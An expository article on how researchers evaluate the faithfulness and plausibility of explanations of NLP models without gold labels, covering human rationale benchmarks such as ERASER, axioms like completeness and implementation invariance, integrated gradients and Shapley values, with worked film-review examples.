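# Measuring the Interpretability of NLP Explanations Without Gold Labels

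## Explanations of language models and two ways to judge them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. Interpretability research in NLP tries to explain why language models produce the outputs they do. A modern language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and returns a label or more text. Anyone with access to the model can inspect the arithmetic, but it doesn't directly show why the model produced a particular output. An explanation is a statement about why the model behaves as it does. It can be a set of highlighted words, a word list, a sentence or a description of some internal part of the model.

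*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for explanations to "incompleteness". People want a system to be safe or fair but cannot express these goals as a quantity to optimise, so they ask for explanations that they can check against the goals. The law sometimes requires explanations too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of American lenders, who must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, even when a machine-learning model made the decision.

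Most explanations that NLP researchers test are post-hoc, meaning that a method produces them after training, for a model that nobody designed to be explained. Other models have a structure that supplies the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on them.

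### One sentence, four explanations

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates many of them with one fragment of a film review: "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy". In its invented example, a classifier rates the fragment positive with probability 0.91. The data set also labels the fragment positive, so it is easy to mark the prediction as right, but no such label exists for the reason the classifier gave that probability.

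An input feature explanation, also called an attribution, scores each of the fragment's eight tokens (words or pieces of words) by how much it mattered to the prediction. One simple method uses the gradient, which measures how much the 0.91 would change if the numbers that encode a token changed very slightly. Each token has many such numbers, and the method usually combines their gradients into a single magnitude, which loses the sign. A high score for "unpredictable" would then not show whether the word pushed the classifier towards "positive" or away from it. LIME, another popular method, runs the classifier on many variants of the sentence, for instance with some words masked, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, which gives signed scores. A rationale is a subset of the words, perhaps "best" and "unpredictable", presented without scores as the reason for the prediction.

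A vocabulary explanation covers the whole model instead of one prediction. Language models store each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a researcher can list the words with the highest values in one dimension of the embeddings. Madsen and colleagues invent three such lists. Most readers will see film genres in one of them, "suspense, drama, comedy", but it is hard to see a common theme in another, "handsome, feel, unpredictable". The word intrusion test measures whether people find a common theme in such a list.

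The explanation can also be a sentence that justifies the answer, such as "unpredictable comedies are funny". The survey gives this as an example of what CAGE would write. In CAGE, a second language model learns from explanations written by crowd workers and then continues the text after "positive because". The classifier passes only its answer to this model. CAGE's developers found that the second model wrote much the same sentences without the answer, so it is doubtful that the sentences depend on the classifier at all.

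A description of a latent concerns the inside of a model. At each layer the network produces an activation, a long list of numbers, and single numbers in it seldom have one clear meaning. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input by way of an internal code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have a code longer than the input, but only a few of the code's units can be active at a time. In one formulation that *Position* (2025) sets out, a primer on the method within a longer argument for its use, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code:

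‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation, z the code, x̂ the reconstruction and λ the weight of the penalty. One unit of the code is a latent, or a "feature" in many papers.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this formula does not reward latents for meaning anything. A person or a language model assigns the meaning afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active and writing down what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists one that would suit the film review. It is number 2761 of the 24,576 in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and it is active on 0.782% of tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "phrases related to admiration or approval", and GPT-4o mini as "expressions of appreciation and admiration for cinematic elements". Praise for a restaurant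 should activate the latent if the first description is right, but not if the second is. A bad description may therefore be the describer's fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adds that a latent could be interpretable even if its meaning does not fit into a few words, and recommends studying the latents directly.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

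Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients using its explanations, and researchers measure the quality of the diagnoses. The baseline should be how much human-written explanations help people do the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, and according to Madsen and colleagues, NLP researchers rarely run them.

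Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. In forward simulation, for example, participants see the film review with its highlighted words and predict which label the classifier gave, whether or not that label was correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. It computes a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as sparsity, which for an attribution could be the number of words with a score above zero. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept sparsity as a proxy only if earlier studies with people have shown that sparser explanations are better.

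Madsen and colleagues adopt the three terms but change the meaning of two. In their survey, functional-groundedness is how well an explanation reflects the model, and human-groundedness is how useful it is to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the terms to classify evaluation procedures, whereas the survey uses these two for the qualities that the procedures are supposed to measure. Sparsity, for example, is a functionally-grounded measure in the 2017 sense because a computer can count the words in an explanation. It is not evidence of functional-groundedness in the survey's sense, because a short explanation can list words the model did not rely on. Both usages are still current. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, follows the older one and puts brevity and agreement with human expectations under "functionality-grounded", alongside faithfulness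 to the model.

### What other papers call them

Most papers use other words for the two qualities, and some of the words have more than one meaning.

| Term | Usual meaning | Closest quality | Other meaning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects the model | Functional-groundedness | |
| Fidelity | The same as faithfulness | Functional-groundedness | How often a simpler stand-in model makes the same decisions as the original |
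| Simulatability | How well people can predict the model's output | Human-groundedness | |
| Comprehensibility | How easily people understand an explanation | Human-groundedness | How closely it matches the reasons an expert would pick |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation looks to people | Neither | Agreement with human expectations, scored by a formula |

Even the definition of faithfulness is less settled than it appears in the table. Jacovi and Goldberg want an explanation to match the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues want it to match the model's behaviour on a particular input. Behaviour is easier to check, but two models can give the same outputs through different reasoning.

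Madsen and colleagues observe that papers often confuse human-groundedness with functional-groundedness. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar complaint about plausibility and faithfulness, and think the confusion is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing in it would make the judge doubt it. Plausibility is also easy to mistake for usefulness, since people can find an explanation convincing even when it doesn't help them do any task better.

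Forward simulation is hard to assign to either category. Doshi-Velez and Kim count it as human-grounded, while Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way to check fidelity when the explanation cannot make decisions by itself. Both views have some merit, because participants who predict the model well presumably had an explanation that was both readable and informative about the model. When they predict badly, however, the result does not show which of the two qualities was missing.

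### Why the two qualities pull apart

The main reason is what people want from an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology, finds that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a very large number. Miller gives an example from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The story's causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident, but people cite only a handful.

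People tend to pick unusual events as causes. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to complete an "if only" sentence that would undo the accident. Participants tended to change the victim's route when it was unusual, and his departure time when he had taken his normal route but left early. They did this even though a yellow light and a truck driver on drugs were also necessary causes in both versions. People also select causes by contrast. They want to know why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, and they cite whatever makes the difference.

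Madsen and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a language model suited to people can reflect the model perfectly, because a selective explanation leaves out part of the model. How much this matters depends on whether an omission counts as an error. A heat-map that marks only one of several words the classifier relied on is correct about that word but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues treat incompleteness and incorrectness as a single failing because both misrepresent the model. By that standard, every readable explanation is somewhat unfaithful. The survey proposes comparing equally selective explanations to find which reflects the model best. Jacovi and Goldberg also give up on perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will always be wrong on some inputs. They would rather measure whether it is faithful enough for a given task or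 kind of input.

Besides omitting causes, a selective explanation can emphasize the wrong ones. People prefer to hear about unusual causes, but a model's output may not depend most on those. In the film review, a reader may well prefer "unpredictable" to "most" as the reason for the 0.91 because it is more striking, regardless of how the classifier used either word.

Madsen and colleagues briefly mention printing all the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, as an extreme form of explanation. The weights and the network's architecture together determine every output, so no explanation could be more faithful. But a person who reads through millions of weights learns nothing about why the comedy got 0.91.

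At the opposite extreme, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right and make better decisions. These explanations are useful and often persuasive, but they are all false, because the coloured words and marks had no special part in the prediction. Good results in an application-grounded test therefore cannot establish faithfulness.

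Real systems have milder versions of the problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs and a second to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and does not directly reward truth. The paragraphs read well, but some contain falsehoods. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. They also report causal evidence for the descriptions. Where a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was about to rhyme on "rabbit", they rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and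 added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld consider the training criterion insufficient. To rebuild an activation, the second model needs only a text that distinguishes it from others, and such a text can wrongly describe what the activation does. The rhyme experiment partly answers this objection by showing that some of the content affects the output, but it does not confirm the other statements in the same paragraphs. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that plausibility and faithfulness conflict more sharply in these models than in older ones because they are larger and more complex.

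### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two terms from psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), help in judging the tests themselves. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant conditions change, such as the day or the scorer. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting the highlighted words in the film review is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness. Human ratings can be unreliable. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the raters' cultural background.

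For faithfulness, validity is harder to establish than reliability. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the classifier would call the review positive from "best" alone or from "unpredictable comedy" alone. One of the measures keeps only the highlighted words, and it gives a high score to an explanation that highlights "best" because the prediction does not change. Another deletes the highlighted words, and it gives the same explanation a low score because the prediction does not change then either. Each measure can return the same score on every repetition, so better reliability would not end the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that an explanation "accurately reflects the model", which does not specify which comparisons should count. They argue that the choice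 has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation and the rules of the setting, such as those that govern a lender's refusal notice.

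## Why correct explanations cannot be labelled in advance

Researchers usually test a classifier against gold labels, answers that somebody has fixed in advance as correct, such as "positive" for the film review. Madsen and colleagues argue that nobody can mark an attribution in this way. They make the argument in a few lines, which amount to the following steps:

1. A gold label for an attribution would state correctly how much each word mattered to the model.
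2. If people could write such labels, they would not need an explanation method.
3. People do need explanation methods.
4. Therefore people cannot write the labels.
5. Without labels, evidence of functional-groundedness can come only from proxy measures and from axioms, the properties that researchers require of every acceptable method.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because people also use models for tasks they can do themselves. They can label the sentiment of a film review by reading it, but they still train classifiers because reading millions of reviews takes too much work. Similarly, someone might be able to work out the correct attribution for a few predictions and still want a method for the rest. A better argument for the step is that people can't work out correct attributions at all. A person can learn what a review means by reading it, but not which words a particular network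 used. Jacovi and Goldberg argued similarly a year earlier that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

Step 3 holds for large neural networks but not for every model. The weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, show how much each word counts, at least when the words vary independently. Researchers can also train a network on data with a planted answer. Gold labels exist in both cases, but few people need these models explained.

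Step 5 depends on how broadly "proxy measure" is defined. Researchers also compare explanations with random ones or with the output of another method. Neither comparison uses a correct explanation, so both count as proxies in a broad sense. Madsen and colleagues still expect that researchers can develop highly principled proxies, and they ask reviewers to value papers that try.

### Undefined, unknowable or expensive

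Correct explanations may be unavailable because they do not exist, because people cannot know them, or because finding them takes too much time or money.

Gold labels may not exist, because the question they would answer is too vague. "How much did 'best' matter?" has no single answer until somebody decides what to compare the sentence with. It could be the sentence without the word, with a blank in its place, or with "worst" instead. Shanklin and colleagues' view that faithfulness is incompletely specified lends some support to this. If they are right, even perfect knowledge of the network would not produce a gold label.

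Other researchers write as if the answer exists but is out of reach. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the reasoning process of deep models inaccessible. *DeepFaith* (2025), which presents a method for training explanation models, describes correct explanations as "inherently unavailable". Taken literally, these claims are too strong, since researchers can inspect all of a model's arithmetic and lack only a way to turn it into a statement about words.

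*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) is more cautious, calling the correct attribution "challenging" to obtain for real data. It defines this attribution as a list of numbers, g = (g₁, …, g_D), where g_j is the true contribution of feature j to the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. One difficulty is that removing a feature usually means replacing it, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data.

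Shapley values, which come from game theory, are impractical to compute exactly for long texts. They divide a prediction among the tokens by averaging what each token adds to every combination of the others. A text of T tokens has 2^T combinations. The film review's eight tokens give 256, which a computer can easily work through. The full-length reviews in one common data set average 774 tokens, which gives about 10^233 combinations, so methods such as Kernel SHAP only approximate the values.

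For a short text, exact Shapley values could serve as gold labels for a faster approximation, but they would not show whether Shapley values are the right definition of importance. Someone must still decide how to represent an absent word, and according to *DeepFaith* the method assumes that features contribute independently, like players in a cooperative game. An attribution may therefore have no correct value until somebody picks a definition, and finding that value may then take a lot of computation. A person cannot write the label by reading the text in either case, which is enough for Madsen and colleagues' argument.

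### Explanations that researchers can check directly

Madsen and colleagues make this argument about input feature explanations, and it does not apply to every other kind. An adversarial example, for instance, explains a model's limits by showing a rewording that makes it fail. In an invented case from their survey, a classifier gives a film review a 0.91 probability of being positive, but only 0.13 when the review is reworded as "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year". Researchers can run the classifier to check that the prediction changed, and read both sentences to check that the meaning stayed the same. Human judgement is appropriate for checking the meaning because that is a question about English. Automated searches for adversarial examples are less reliable, since they depend on a second model's estimate of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

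Even a verified adversarial example proves only that the classifier fails on that rewording. Whether the classifier relied on the original word order is again a question about importance, and there is no gold label for the answer.

Another kind of explanation lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on a text would change if a given example had been missing from the training data. Researchers can test these estimates by removing examples and retraining the model. Madsen and colleagues describe a test in which Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov did this with BERT, a language model from Google. Removing the 10% of training examples ranked most influential reduced the model's performance significantly more than removing the least influential 10% or a random 10%. This result supports the ranking as a whole, but not the score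 of any single example, because checking one score would take a separate training run.

Rules about behaviour allow similar checks. If the rule is that a certain rewording flips 4% of a classifier's predictions, researchers can apply the rewording to a whole data set and count the flipped predictions. All of these explanations include a prediction about what will happen after a change that researchers can make. A score of 0.6 for "best" includes no such prediction unless somebody defines what the score means, so the gold-label argument applies to it.

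### How ERASER collects and scores human highlights

Despite this argument, researchers have collected many explanations from people and scored models against them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked rationales. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and answering questions. The texts range from sentence pairs that average 16 tokens to clinical trial reports that average 4,761.

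Annotators marked the words or sentences that support the correct label, and each data set had its own rules. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, but could highlight words only in the second sentence when it did neither. Many of the original annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for part of the test data. They measured agreement between annotators on six of the data sets and found Cohen's kappa values from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

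The benchmark has several scores for agreement between a model's rationale and the human one. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of tokens shared by a model's passage and a human passage, divided by the number of tokens in at least one of them. A passage counts as a match if its IOU is above 0.5, and an F1 score combines precision (the fraction of the model's passages that match) with recall (the fraction of the human passages that the model found). Another F1 score does the same for single tokens. For attributions, the benchmark uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the tokens that people marked receive the highest scores. Separate scores are based on deleting words to test whether the prediction depends on them.

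All of the agreement scores vary with the instructions that annotators received. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 data sets of human explanations, give the example of a scathing film review. An annotator asked for sufficient evidence may mark only "extraordinarily horrendous", while one asked for all the evidence will add "waste any more words on it". If the shorter answer is the gold label, a model that highlights all eight words has a token precision of 2/8 and an F1 score of 0.4, although it found everything that the more thorough annotator would mark. In controlled experiments, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found that precise instructions increased agreement on some data sets, and that experimenters could steer annotators towards a particular pattern of highlights. High agreement may therefore partly reflect shared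 instructions. It is evidence that the highlights are reliable, but it does not show whether they are a valid standard for faithfulness.

### Why agreement measures plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, partly because an explanation method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. In another of the survey's invented examples, the classifier mistakes "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" for a positive review. An annotator looking for evidence of the correct label, "negative", would mark "unfulfilling". A faithful explanation of the classifier's answer might highlight "handsome" and would score zero against that annotation. The human rationale reflects what the model should have done, so agreement with it shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

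The problem remains when the prediction is right. Suppose that "year" occurred almost only in positive reviews in the training data, because critics like to write "the year's best", and that the classifier learned to rely on this word alone. It correctly calls the comedy positive. An annotator marks "best" and "unpredictable" as the reasons, and three explanations then receive the following scores:

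| Highlighted words | True of the classifier? | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "year" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "year", "best" | Partly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "best", "unpredictable" | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking is the reverse of the correct one, so a developer who used it would choose the explanation method that hides the classifier's fault.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion with a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. They keep the explanation but replace the model with one that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful. The F1 scores in the table would not change either, because they compare two sets of words without using the model.

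According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers who nevertheless treat human highlights as ground truth assume that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended reasons. Results from ERASER count against this. DeYoung and colleagues tested a film review classifier in which one part selects passages and a second part predicts the sentiment from those passages alone. When they trained it without human highlights, it reached an F1 score of 0.920 for sentiment, but its passages hardly ever matched the human ones (IOU F1 of 0.012). Text that people would not have chosen was enough for accurate predictions. However, the first part processes the whole review, so its choice of passages might itself signal the sentiment to the second part.

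Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, where it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. People need the question to answer, so they would expect an explanation to mention it, but a faithful explanation of this model might not. The model did not need the question to reach these answers, though it may still have used the question when it was present.

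One suggested remedy is to compare explanations with human ones only when the prediction is correct and confident. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, includes it in its online guide to evaluation measures. The remedy would exclude the "handsome" example but not the "year" example. It would not have helped with RACE either. Without the question, the model kept 68.4% of its correct answers but only 55.4% of its wrong ones, so selecting the correct answers would have favoured cases where the question mattered less.

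Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human highlights carries some information. Many attribution methods don't use these highlights, so if their output resembles them, the resemblance may come from the model. It may also come from the method, which might generally favour rare or emotive words. Disagreement is even harder to interpret, because either the explanation or the model may be at fault.

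DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with people measures plausibility and does not establish what the model relied on. In their results for film reviews, attention weights agreed with people better than LIME's scores did (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME did better when they deleted words. On a set of commonsense questions, even random scores agreed with people better than LIME's did (0.594 against 0.544). On two other data sets, however, LIME came first on both agreement and the deletion test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares three kinds of highlights, also reports a trade-off between agreement with annotators and one of the deletion scores.

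Human rationales may not even describe human reasoning correctly. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) draws on psychology to argue that people can give a valid label without being able to explain how they arrived at it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. If annotators cannot reliably report their own reasons, the words they highlight are a poor guide to a network's reasons.

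### Gold explanations and benefit to users

Schuff and colleagues examine whether agreement with human explanations might still be a good measure of how much an explanation helps people. They assume that explanations are faithful and study only the quality that users perceive. They argue that researchers who score against gold explanations assume a higher score means a greater benefit to users, and that few had tested this assumption.

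Schuff and colleagues ran their test on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark in which systems must also select the sentences that support their answers. Its leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, a score that combines overlap with the gold answers and with the gold sentences. They took ten systems from the leaderboard and made five artificial ones, including one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers saw a single system's output for 25 questions and rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

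Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. Joint F1 correlated moderately with ratings of how well the explanation showed where the answer came from. A factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, grouped the automatic scores for answers with people's ratings of correctness, but did not group Joint F1 with any human rating. Joint F1's correlation with the ratings also weakened among later submissions and sometimes became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

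The decline over time is tentative evidence because it rests on ten real systems, each rated by five people, with even fewer systems in any one period. The weak correlations are better supported because earlier studies found them too. In one study that Schuff and colleagues cite, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with human ratings of explanations, while two different human ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other. However, apart from the time people took, the HotpotQA study measured their opinions of the explanations, not how much the explanations helped them.

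### Scoring explanations against the classifier's own output

*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) measures faithfulness without using reference explanations. It trains a system to write short explanations for a chest X-ray classifier, which predicts diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and findings that can be evidence for them, such as lung opacity. An earlier score checked whether a generated explanation mentioned the same evidence as a reference explanation from a radiologist's report. Rio-Torto and colleagues instead check whether it mentions the evidence that the classifier predicted. In one example, the reference mentions a lung opacity that the classifier did not predict, so they hold that the generated explanation should not mention it either.

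The change affects most of their data, because only 128 of the 1,038 explanations in their main comparison of post-hoc versions concerned cases in which the classifier got both the diagnosis and the evidence right. They still use the reference explanations to judge plausibility, but only for these correct cases. The evidence score and the similarity to the reference explanations sometimes moved in opposite directions. One addition to the training procedure, intended to improve faithfulness, raised the evidence score from 7.6 to 9.3 but lowered the similarity from 50.4 to 47.5.

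The evidence score is still a proxy. The system receives the classifier's predictions as input, so it can name the right finding by copying it from them. A match shows that the explanation is consistent with the classifier's output, but not that the finding led the classifier to the diagnosis.

### Legitimate uses of human rationales

Human rationales are appropriate for judging plausibility and for training models. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses: extra training data for a task, training data for models that explain their own predictions, and a standard for judging plausibility. Recent papers mostly keep to these uses. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports overlap with human highlights as plausibility and measures faithfulness separately. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still calls such highlights ground truth, but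 in its discussion of plausibility.

A highlighted passage can teach a model by showing it which part of a long text justifies the label. DeYoung and colleagues cite work which found that, for some tasks, marking the passage takes annotators little extra effort. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) judges human explanations by how much they help a model predict, rather than simply treating them as a gold standard. It found that even explanations earlier reviewers had criticised as low-quality can help. However, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human explanations are costly and inconsistent, and that they sometimes make a model's predictions worse.

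Human rationales can also help to evaluate the model itself, once other evidence has shown what it relies on. If a developer knew that the film review classifier relied on "year", and not on the human rationale of "best" and "unpredictable", they could conclude that the classifier was faulty and look for the cause in the training data.

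## Axioms that an explanation method should satisfy

Axioms are properties that every acceptable explanation method must have. They can partly replace the missing gold labels because they rule out methods without stating the correct explanation of any case. One common axiom requires a score of zero for every word that the classifier ignores. If a method gives an ignored word in the film review a positive score, it fails, even if nobody knows the correct scores for the rest of the review. Some methods have been proven never to make this error with any model.

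Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could not devise an experiment that showed whether an attribution's poor result came from the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method. A proof about the method avoids this problem. It also holds for every data set, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods.

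### Sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance

In their axioms, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, that represents the absence of information. F(x) is the model's output, and A_F(x, x′) = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the scores for the n features.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0 |
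| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | If F does not depend on xᵢ, then aᵢ = 0 |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input | Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then A_F(x, x′) = A_G(x, x′) |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two models gets the weighted sum of their scores | A for bF + cG equals b·A_F + c·A_G |

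The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can be responsible. But the function is flat at x = 2, so a method that uses the gradient there as its score gives x a score of 0.

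Their own method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in output. In practice, a computer sums the gradients at separate points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

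Implementation invariance rules out other methods. DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network layer by layer, fails on this pair of networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. That output rises from 0 at a baseline of zeros to 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same scores in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Each pair of scores adds up to 1, the change in output, so a check for completeness would not detect the discrepancy.

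Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms lead almost inevitably to their method. Each path from the baseline to the input defines an attribution method, and they cited a theorem from economics that only these path methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) later showed that the claim about path methods needs another axiom, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. With that axiom added, the axioms still allow averages over several paths, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds further axioms to single out the straight line.

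### Shapley values and their uniqueness theorem

The Shapley value is one of these averages. Its paths switch features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's score is its average effect when its turn comes:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

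Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating these values. They consider explanations that consist of a base value φ₀ plus a score for each feature, and they require three properties:

- Local accuracy: φ₀ + Σ φᵢ = f(x). This is completeness if φ₀ is the output for the baseline.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets φᵢ = 0.
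- Consistency: if the model changes from v to v′ and feature i now adds at least as much to every combination of the others, its score must not fall. In symbols, if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φ′ᵢ ≥ φᵢ.

According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. The theorem relies on a game theory result that also assumes symmetry, meaning that two features adding the same amount to every combination get the same score. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency already implied symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis (van Batenburg, 2025), refutes this with a counterexample. Suppose either of two features alone gives an output of 1, and both together give 3. A method that removes the features in a fixed order assigns 2 to the first one removed and 1 to the other. This method satisfies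 all three properties for every model, but it gives the two features different scores even though they contribute equally. Their Shapley values are 1.5 each. The theorem holds once symmetry is added to the axioms and van Batenburg's other corrections are made.

### Two words, two baselines

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone defines v(S), which for text includes choosing what replaces an absent word. Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "unpredictable comedy" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One developer blanks out absent words, while another replaces them with the corresponding words of "predictable drama". The scores below are invented.

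| Words kept from the review | Absent words blank | Absent words from "predictable drama" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "unpredictable" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "comedy" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With two words there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. With blanks:

φ(unpredictable) = ½[(0.30 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0

φ(comedy) = ½[(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.30)] = 0.40

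With "predictable drama":

φ(unpredictable) = ½[(0.70 − 0.20) + (0.90 − 0.30)] = 0.55

φ(comedy) = ½[(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0.15

The more important word is "comedy" in the first explanation and "unpredictable" in the second, yet both explanations satisfy every Shapley axiom. The first pair of scores adds up to 0.90 − 0.50, the second to 0.90 − 0.20, and the other axioms hold because both explanations use the same formula. One developer compared the review with no text and the other compared it with a particular alternative, and the axioms don't determine which comparison is right.

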